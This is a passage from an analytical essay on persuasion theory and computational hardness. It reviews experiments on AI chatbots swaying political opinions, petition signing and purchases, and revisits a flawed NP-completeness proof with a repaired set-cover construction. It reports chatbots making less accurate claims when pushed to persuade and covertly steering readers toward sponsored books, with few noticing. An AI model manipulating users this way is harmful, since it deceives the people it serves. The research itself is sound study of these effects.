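When the researchers supplied the probabilities and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded other language models in 98 percent of cases with messages that included the calculation, and in 83 percent with the same argument in everyday language. Ordinary persuasive techniques succeeded in less than 60 percent. When the models had to work out the numbers themselves, the everyday-language argument did best, succeeding in 96 percent of cases compared with about 85 percent for ordinary techniques. Training on about 1,700 successful dialogues raised the success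 rate of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters from 51 to 95 percent when its messages included the calculation.

However, the seller doesn't have to follow the rule he states. Suppose half of all cars are good. If he praises every good car and 80 percent of the bad ones, a praised car is good with probability 56 percent. If he states that rule but praises every car, the probability is only 50 percent, and the buyer sees the same message. A sceptical buyer would treat the stated rule as cheap talk, so the success rates partly measure how readily language models believe such statements. The scenarios also have only two states, which makes the best scheme easy to compute by hand, so they test whether a model can communicate a scheme rather than whether it can solve a hard problem to find one.

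### Political conversations with people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the experiments on people. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards that position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them 15.9 points.

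Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but differed in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Personalization added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. This is surprising if knowing the receiver's type helps a sender a lot, as it helped the shop with casual and sceptical customers. But the models were given only a person's initial opinion, her reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as her age and party. Even without these details, a model could get information about her from the conversation. A platform with years of purchase records might gain more from personalizing.

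In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues directly tested learning from feedback. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

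Commercial models gained only 0.6 points from this method, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A sender using this method can find only messages that he would suggest himself. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. Choosing among replies by their predicted persuasive effect also lowered accuracy slightly. The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims, since a model instructed to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

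### Competing with human persuaders

A sender who falls short of the optimum can still be more persuasive than his rivals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly. None of the study's 318 estimates of individual people's persuasiveness, across these and other groups, was higher than the AI's average.

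The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. If it had been better than people at finding the right message, it should have kept some of its lead under those limits. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted how persuasive it was, for both people and AI.

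### Signatures, donations and purchases

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. In two studies with a total of 14,779 participants, a conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it won fewer signatures than any of the seven other strategies.

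A sender who learns from changes in opinion may therefore become no better at getting people to act. Platforms have an advantage because they record actions such as clicks and purchases. The eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signatures, and a strategy that combined the others did best. They may all be close to the best possible result, or there may be a much better message that nobody has tried.

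*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the example of a shop that recommends one of many products. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a large catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22 percent of readers chose one, about what chance would produce. Putting sponsored books first in a chatbot's suggestions made no significant difference. But when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to choose sponsored books, 61 percent did, and only 22 percent reported noticing any bias. The chatbot argued for a sponsored book based on what each customer wanted, without a signaling scheme for the whole catalogue.

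Five models from different companies produced similar results, so the choice of model seems not to have mattered much. The chatbot changed which book people chose, but it didn't make them value a book more. About two thirds of readers chose to exchange their book for a dollar, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them.

### What the Bayesian model leaves out

A Bayesian receiver's posteriors must average to her prior, so even the prosecutor's best scheme leaves the judge's average belief in guilt at one third. The political experiments measure average shifts in opinion, which no scheme in the Bayesian model can produce.

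In these experiments, the AI argued for an assigned position whether or not it was right. A Bayesian receiver who knew this would find the arguments sometimes better and sometimes worse than she expected, so over many issues her beliefs about the facts should not move towards the AI's side on average. The participants moved by 9.4 points. They didn't know the sender's rule, and their opinions depend on values as well as facts, so the formal optimum doesn't limit this kind of persuasion. No one has computed what the best possible conversation would achieve, so fifteen points might be close to the maximum or far below it.

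The choice of a book is closer to an action in the model, but most of the readers didn't know that the chatbot was promoting anything. The 61 percent success rate was measured on mostly uninformed readers, so it is weak evidence of how close the chatbot came to the best scheme for readers who know its rule.

### Trust, attention and reach

People resist more when they know what the sender is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a label identifying it as AI, which almost everyone had realised anyway. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

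Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found a similar effect among 3,208 Americans. A short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively reduced the change in people's opinions by 48 percent. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

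Both experiments suggest that much of the chatbots' success depends on people not thinking about the sender's motives. A sender with more computing power would face the same resistance from people who do think about them. But warnings may help less when people are shopping. Salvi and colleagues told some readers that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored", but 55 percent still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Perhaps a reader who sees several appealing books loses little by taking the sponsored one, so has little reason to resist.

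People also have limited time and forget what they hear. Conversations in the contest with debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. Few voters would give a campaign's chatbot that long. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, their AI raised more money for a charity than professional canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new request about four and a half months later. A platform that talks with the same people every week might sustain its influence, but these experiments didn't test repeated persuasion on the same issue.

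If a shortage of computation were the main limit, more computation should help a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues' estimated trend implies that using a hundred times as much computation in initial training would add about three points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Their method of choosing among replies is closer to a search for the best message, and it helped commercial models only slightly. These are weak tests, because neither a larger model nor a choice among a dozen replies comes near an exhaustive search. But the limits the researchers could observe directly came from trust, attention and the amount of information people received, and a fast algorithm for every NP problem would not remove them.

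A computational limit might still appear in larger problems. Researchers could look for one by comparing simple rules and a learned sender with exact solutions on catalogues of growing size, using an upper bound where the exact optimum is too hard to compute. If the learned sender stayed close to the optimum with 40 differing products, premise 4 would fail for that shop.

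## Whether a sender's shortfall helps the receiver

Premise 5 of the protective argument is that the receiver keeps whatever the sender fails to gain. If it is false, the other four premises do not show that hardness protects receivers, because a platform could persuade badly without leaving its users any better off. Testing the premise requires a baseline, since a receiver can be better off than she would be with no information and still worse off than she would be with full information.

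### Protected compared with what

A Bayesian receiver who knows the sender's scheme never expects to do worse than she would with no information, even if the sender has unlimited computing power. She could ignore the message and act as she would have without it, which would give her the same average payoff as having no information. She chooses a different action only when the message makes it look better, and because her posterior is correct, that action is better on average. She still does worse than under full disclosure whenever the sender's vagueness leads her to a worse choice.

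Premise 5 uses another baseline, the sender's optimum. The prosecutor's 300 defendants, 100 of them guilty, show how these comparisons differ. Under every rule in the table where he speaks, he calls all 100 guilty defendants "guilty", and the rules differ in how many innocent ones he also accuses.

| Prosecutor's rule | Convictions if the judge knows the rule | Her correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if she believes every claim |
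|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 200 (2/3) | 200 (2/3) |
| Accuses half of the innocent (his optimum) | 200 | 200 (2/3) | 200 (2/3) |
| Accuses a quarter of the innocent | 150 | 250 (5/6) | 250 (5/6) |
| Accuses 80 percent of the innocent | 0 | 200 (2/3) | 140 (47 percent) |
| Full disclosure | 100 | 300 (all) | 300 (all) |

A prosecutor who accuses too few innocent defendants loses 50 convictions compared with his optimum, and the judge gets 50 more verdicts right. If he accuses too many, only 38 percent of his accusations are true, so the judge acquits everyone, as she would have if he had said nothing. He loses all 200 convictions and she gains nothing. The size of a sender's shortfall is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps the receiver.

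In this example, the prosecutor's errors cannot harm a judge who knows his rule, because his optimal rule already leaves her no better off than if he had stayed silent. This need not hold in other cases.

### Errors that cost both parties

Babichenko and colleagues give an example in which the sender's best scheme also benefits the receiver. In terms of investment, one of two shares will rise, each equally likely, and a client can bet modestly or heavily on either. With a modest bet, she gains 2 if she picks the right share and loses 2 if she doesn't. With a heavy bet, she gains 3 or loses 5. Her adviser gets the same as she does from a modest bet, but he loses 1 if she wins a heavy bet and gains 3 if she loses one.

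Suppose the adviser names the right share with probability q. The client bets modestly if q is below 3/4 and heavily if it is above. At exactly 3/4 the client is indifferent and bets modestly, which the adviser prefers.

| How often the adviser is right | Adviser's average payoff | Client's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (no information) | 0 | 0 |
| 60 percent | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 75 percent (his optimum) | 1 | 1 |
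| 90 percent | −0.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 percent (full disclosure) | −1 | 3 |

If the adviser's messages are vaguer than his optimal ones, the client loses exactly as much as he does, but if they are more precise, she gains. Whether hardness protects her therefore depends on which of these errors a sender makes when he can't find his optimum, and we can't tell which from the hardness theorems.

Some efficient methods fall short of the sender's optimum without helping the receiver. In the earlier example with two stocks, Dughmi and Xu's star scheme lets the adviser succeed half the time instead of 5/9 of the time. The investor's average return is then about 1, the same as with no advice. One of the adviser's two optimal schemes also gives her about 1, but the other, which recommends the high stock whenever its rival is low, gives her 11/9. Using the star scheme instead of this second optimal scheme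 leaves both of them worse off. Full disclosure would give her 13/9, so the second optimal scheme provides half of what she could gain from information.

Without commitment, a sender who finds nothing better than babbling leaves the receiver in her worst equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any equilibrium gives her more than babbling does. In the games they build for the proof, the equilibrium that encodes a solution to the formula is better than babbling for both parties, so a sender who can't find it leaves both worse off than they could be. It is an open problem whether a fast algorithm can come close to the receiver's best equilibrium.

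### A receiver who believes what she hears

The guarantee that messages never hurt the receiver on average holds only if the receiver knows the sender's rule. The last column of the first table shows a judge who believes every accusation. If the prosecutor accuses 80 percent of the innocent, the judge convicts 260 people and is right about only 140 of the 300, far fewer than if she had heard nothing.

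Premise 5 is true for this judge, since she reaches one more correct verdict for each false accusation the prosecutor fails to make. But hardness doesn't stop him from making them, because his best rule is to accuse everybody, which takes no computation.

Computation matters again if a trusting receiver faces a sender who can't lie. A lawyer or an advertiser may be limited to true statements but free to choose which ones to make. Choosing well can be difficult, because what one fact suggests may depend on which others the receiver has heard.

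### Wojtowicz's theorem and the gap in its proof

Wojtowicz turns this choice into a mathematical problem. There is a list of possible worlds with known probabilities, and a claim that is true in some of them. Each fact rules out certain worlds. The sender has a collection of facts and wants to report some of them so that the receiver's probability for the claim reaches a threshold p. The receiver rules out the worlds that the reported facts exclude, without considering why the sender chose those facts.

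Wojtowicz argues that deciding whether the sender can succeed is NP-complete, so a persuasive selection, like a mathematical proof, is hard to find but easy to verify. He uses the result to explain why litigation and public relations have needed so much skilled labour, and why people adopt other people's arguments instead of working out their own. He also notes that some cases are easy. For example, if each fact is a measurement and the claim is that the true average is high, the sender can report the highest measurements.

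His proof starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection together contain every element exactly once. He creates two worlds for each element and one extra world, z, the only one where the claim is true. Fact i is true only in the first world of every element in set i, the second world of every element outside it, and z. The threshold is certainty, so the sender succeeds only if the reported facts rule out every world except z.

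These instances are easy to solve. No fact rules out z, so each additional fact can only remove worlds in which the claim is false. Reporting every fact is therefore optimal for the sender, and one pass through the facts shows whether only z remains. A correct translation from exact cover would thus give a fast algorithm for exact cover and prove that P = NP.

Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, identified the mistaken step. An exact cover requires that no two of the chosen sets overlap, but Wojtowicz's construction ensures only that no element belongs to all of them. For example, no element is in all three of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and together they contain 1, 2 and 3, so reporting all three facts leaves only z and the sender succeeds. Yet there is no exact cover, because any two of the sets overlap and no single set contains all three elements.

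Wojtowicz's original preprint and the version in the proceedings of a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society both contain this construction.

Grastien correctly proves that the problem is easy when the threshold is certainty and NP-hard in general. In his construction, every fact also rules out some worlds in which the claim is true, one for each element of the corresponding set. This works against the sender, who reaches the threshold only by choosing facts whose sets cover every element exactly once.

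### A simpler repair

Set cover is a related problem in which the sets may overlap and the task is to decide whether some k of them together contain every element. It is also NP-hard and leads to a simpler proof.

Suppose a lawyer wants a jury to believe that his client did not commit a burglary. The burglar was either one of four guests already in the house or the client, who would have had to come in through one of four doors or the roof. Before any evidence, each guest has a weight of 1, the client coming through any given door has a weight of 4, and the client coming through the roof has a weight of 1. The weights add up to 21, so the probability that the client is innocent is 4/21, or about 19 percent.

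The lawyer has four security recordings. Each shows that nobody came through two of the doors, but also gives one guest an alibi:

- Recording 1 covers doors 1 and 2 and clears the first guest.
- Recording 2 covers doors 3 and 4 and clears the second guest.
- Recording 3 covers doors 2 and 3 and clears the third guest.
- Recording 4 covers doors 1 and 4 and clears the fourth guest.

The jury will acquit if it thinks the probability of innocence is at least 2/3. If the lawyer shows recordings 1 and 2, he rules out all four doors. That leaves two guests, with a total weight of 2, against a weight of 1 for the roof, so the probability of innocence is exactly 2/3. Recordings 3 and 4 work equally well, but no other selection does.

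| Recordings shown | Weight of remaining guests | Weight of remaining ways in for the client | Probability of innocence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 17 | 19 percent |
| Any one | 3 | 9 | 25 percent |
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 67 percent |
| Any other two | 2 | 5 | 29 percent |
| Any three | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same construction works for any set cover problem. With m recordings, give each door a weight of m and everything else a weight of 1. If the lawyer covers every door with r recordings, the probability of innocence is

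$$\frac{m-r}{m-r+1}$$

which falls as r rises. If he leaves even one door uncovered, the probability is at most m/(2m + 1), which is less than one half. Now set the threshold to (m − k)/(m − k + 1), which is at least one half for any k below m. The lawyer can reach it only if k or fewer recordings cover all the doors, so an algorithm that always determined whether he can succeed would also solve set cover.

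The problem is hard even though there are few possible worlds, only nine in the example. In the standard persuasion model, a sender with so few worlds to consider only has to solve a linear program. The sender here can't mix messages freely, because he has to select from a fixed stock of facts.

In this construction, a lawyer who narrowly misses the best selection can still leave the jury with almost the same belief. Suppose 20 well-chosen recordings out of 60 would cover every door. There are about 4 × 10^15 ways to choose 20 of them. A lawyer who repeatedly adds whichever recording covers the most remaining doors might need 30. The jury's probability of innocence would then be 96.8 percent instead of 97.6 percent, which matters only if the jury's threshold lies between the two. The proof supports premise 1 for this kind of persuasion but gives little support to premise 2.

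### When failing to persuade hides the truth

All four recordings together show that the client came over the roof. If the lawyer fails to find the right pair, the jury therefore avoids acquitting a guilty man, as we would expect from premise 5.

Now add a fifth guest with a weight of 1 whom none of the recordings clears, and suppose this guest is the burglar. The lawyer faces the same search among the same recordings. The right pair makes the jury 75 percent sure that the client is innocent, while a wrong pair makes it only 38 percent sure and all four recordings make it 50 percent sure. If the lawyer can't find the right pair, the jury is further from the truth and may convict an innocent man.

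Computational hardness hinders senders with true claims as much as senders with false ones. Whether it helps receivers overall depends on how often senders are trying to support true claims when they select facts, which is not a question about computation.

### Searching once and checking many times

Even if the search is very expensive, the sender has to do it only once. A company that spends a million dollars finding the best selection of facts and shows it to ten million people pays ten cents per person. If each of them spends ten minutes looking for what the company left out, they spend about 190 years in total.

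By Wojtowicz's theorem, receivers can easily check that the reported facts support the sender's claim, but this doesn't protect them from an unfair selection of facts. A juror who sees only recordings 1 and 2 can quickly confirm that they make innocence twice as likely as guilt, yet she reaches the wrong conclusion because she hasn't seen the other two recordings.

If the receiver had all four recordings, she could find the truth quickly by ruling out, in one pass, every world that any of them excludes. This weakens part of Wojtowicz's explanation for why people are persuadable even when all the relevant information is public. The NP-hard task is to find a selection of facts that supports a given claim, and someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true doesn't need to do that. In his model, she needs time to take in all the facts. He does recognise that limits on attention make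 selective reporting normal, as when an employer asks for no more than three letters of recommendation, and that people need time to notice patterns in what they already know.

Receivers can also share the work of finding missing facts. If everybody sees the same advertisement, one journalist who publishes what it left out can inform all ten million people. This works less well if a platform selects different facts for each person, since publishing what one selection left out may not help someone who saw another.

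A jury could instead adopt a simple rule and refuse to acquit unless it sees every recording. The lawyer then gains nothing from searching for the best pair. But the jury has to know how many recordings exist, and there must be few enough to review, as there are with four. A shopper can't read all 50,000 reviews of a product, and she can't tell whether a shop that shows her ten has chosen them fairly.

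### When the receiver can't work out what to believe

Checking is easy in Wojtowicz's model because the possible worlds can be listed. But if each world is a combination of answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, there are about a trillion worlds, and even a receiver who has every fact may be unable to work out what to believe.

Take a 3-SAT formula, and suppose the facts amount to the following. If the claim is true, all the formula's variables are true. If the claim is false, the variables have some setting that satisfies the formula. Each of these facts is a short statement about a few variables and the claim. If every combination of answers was equally likely beforehand and N settings satisfy the formula, exactly N + 1 worlds remain, and the claim is true in one of them. Her probability for the claim should therefore be

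$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

If no setting of the variables satisfies the formula, the receiver should be certain that the claim is true. If at least one does, she should give the claim a probability of at most one half. Always telling these two cases apart would amount to solving 3-SAT, so even a rough estimate of the right belief is hard to compute, and an exact one requires counting the solutions. The receiver can then no longer easily verify a persuasive message.

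This undermines the first comparison's assumption that the receiver knows what each message implies. She can still guarantee the payoff she would get if the sender stayed silent, by ignoring every message. But she can't always tell which messages are worth following, so she may lose the benefit of honest advice as well.

The receiver's problem is also hard in the evidence model, where a receiver who decides in advance which evidence will convince her can't always efficiently secure much more than half of her best achievable result. If she wants to be right as often as possible, she can be right at least half the time without looking at any evidence, by always convicting or always acquitting, whichever is right more often. The difficulty is in finding the best rule, not in committing to it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* cites an earlier theorem by Glazer and Rubinstein that the best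 rule is also part of an equilibrium, so she could follow it without committing.

### Limits that make a sender disclose more

A receiver can sometimes get more information by limiting what she can do, without any difficult computation. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, consider a professor who recommends students to a department for interviews. He wants all his students to get interviews, but if only some can, he prefers the strong ones.

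Suppose 100 of 300 students are strong, and the department gains 1 from interviewing a strong student and loses 1 from interviewing a weak one. With no limit on interviews, the professor recommends the 100 strong students and 100 weak ones. The department interviews them all and gains nothing overall. If it can hold only 120 interviews and he still recommends 200 students, it has to pick 120 of them at random, and only about 60 will be strong. He does better to recommend the 100 strong students and 20 weak ones, which gives the department a net gain of 80.

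Su and colleagues prove that with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never makes such a receiver worse off, provided that it would still let her act correctly in every case if she knew the truth. The sender must also prefer, as the professor does, that whatever action she takes suits the state. The theorem assumes that the sender always plays optimally, so this protection doesn't depend on limits to his computing power. It can fail with three states, where Su and colleagues give an example in which a tighter limit leaves the receiver strictly worse off. A department that distinguishes weak, good and outstanding students therefore can't assume that having fewer places will get it better advice.
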